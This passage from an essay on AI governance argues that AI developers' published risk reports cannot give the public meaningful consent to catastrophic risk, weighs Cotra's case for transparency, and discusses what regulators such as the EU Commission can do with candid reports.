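Disclosure protects people mainly by letting them act on it. A smoker who reads the warning on a packet can decide not to buy it. Montgomery could have chosen a caesarean if she had been told of the risk. A person who reads an AI developer's risk report cannot refuse the risk, however good the information is. Among the documents in the table, developers ask for agreement only in the terms of service, and that agreement is not consent to catastrophic risk.

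A developer may answer that the reports are meant to help regulators, researchers and rival companies, not to obtain consent from individuals. Ajeya Cotra, who works with METR, defends openness on roughly these lines in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra argues that the companies' safety claims are currently too vague to verify or disprove, and wants them to publish far more of the underlying evidence. Companies could then copy one another's precautions. Scientists outside the industry, who would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less from rapid development, could help set standards, and everyone could see which evaluators were thorough.

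These benefits are real and don't depend on treating the public as patients. But a developer who defends disclosure this way no longer claims that it makes people's exposure consensual. The value of the reports then depends on what someone with authority does after reading them.

Disclosure can prompt governments to act. The Medicare breach did little damage, but once Australians knew about it, their government set up a taskforce and had another reason to introduce an AI safety law in 2027. The EU's AI Office has more power than most readers of these reports, because since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to require a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model that breaks the AI Act. Given a candid report, the Commission could refuse to allow a dangerous model on the market on behalf of 450 million Europeans, but it could not stop the company from training that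 model in California.
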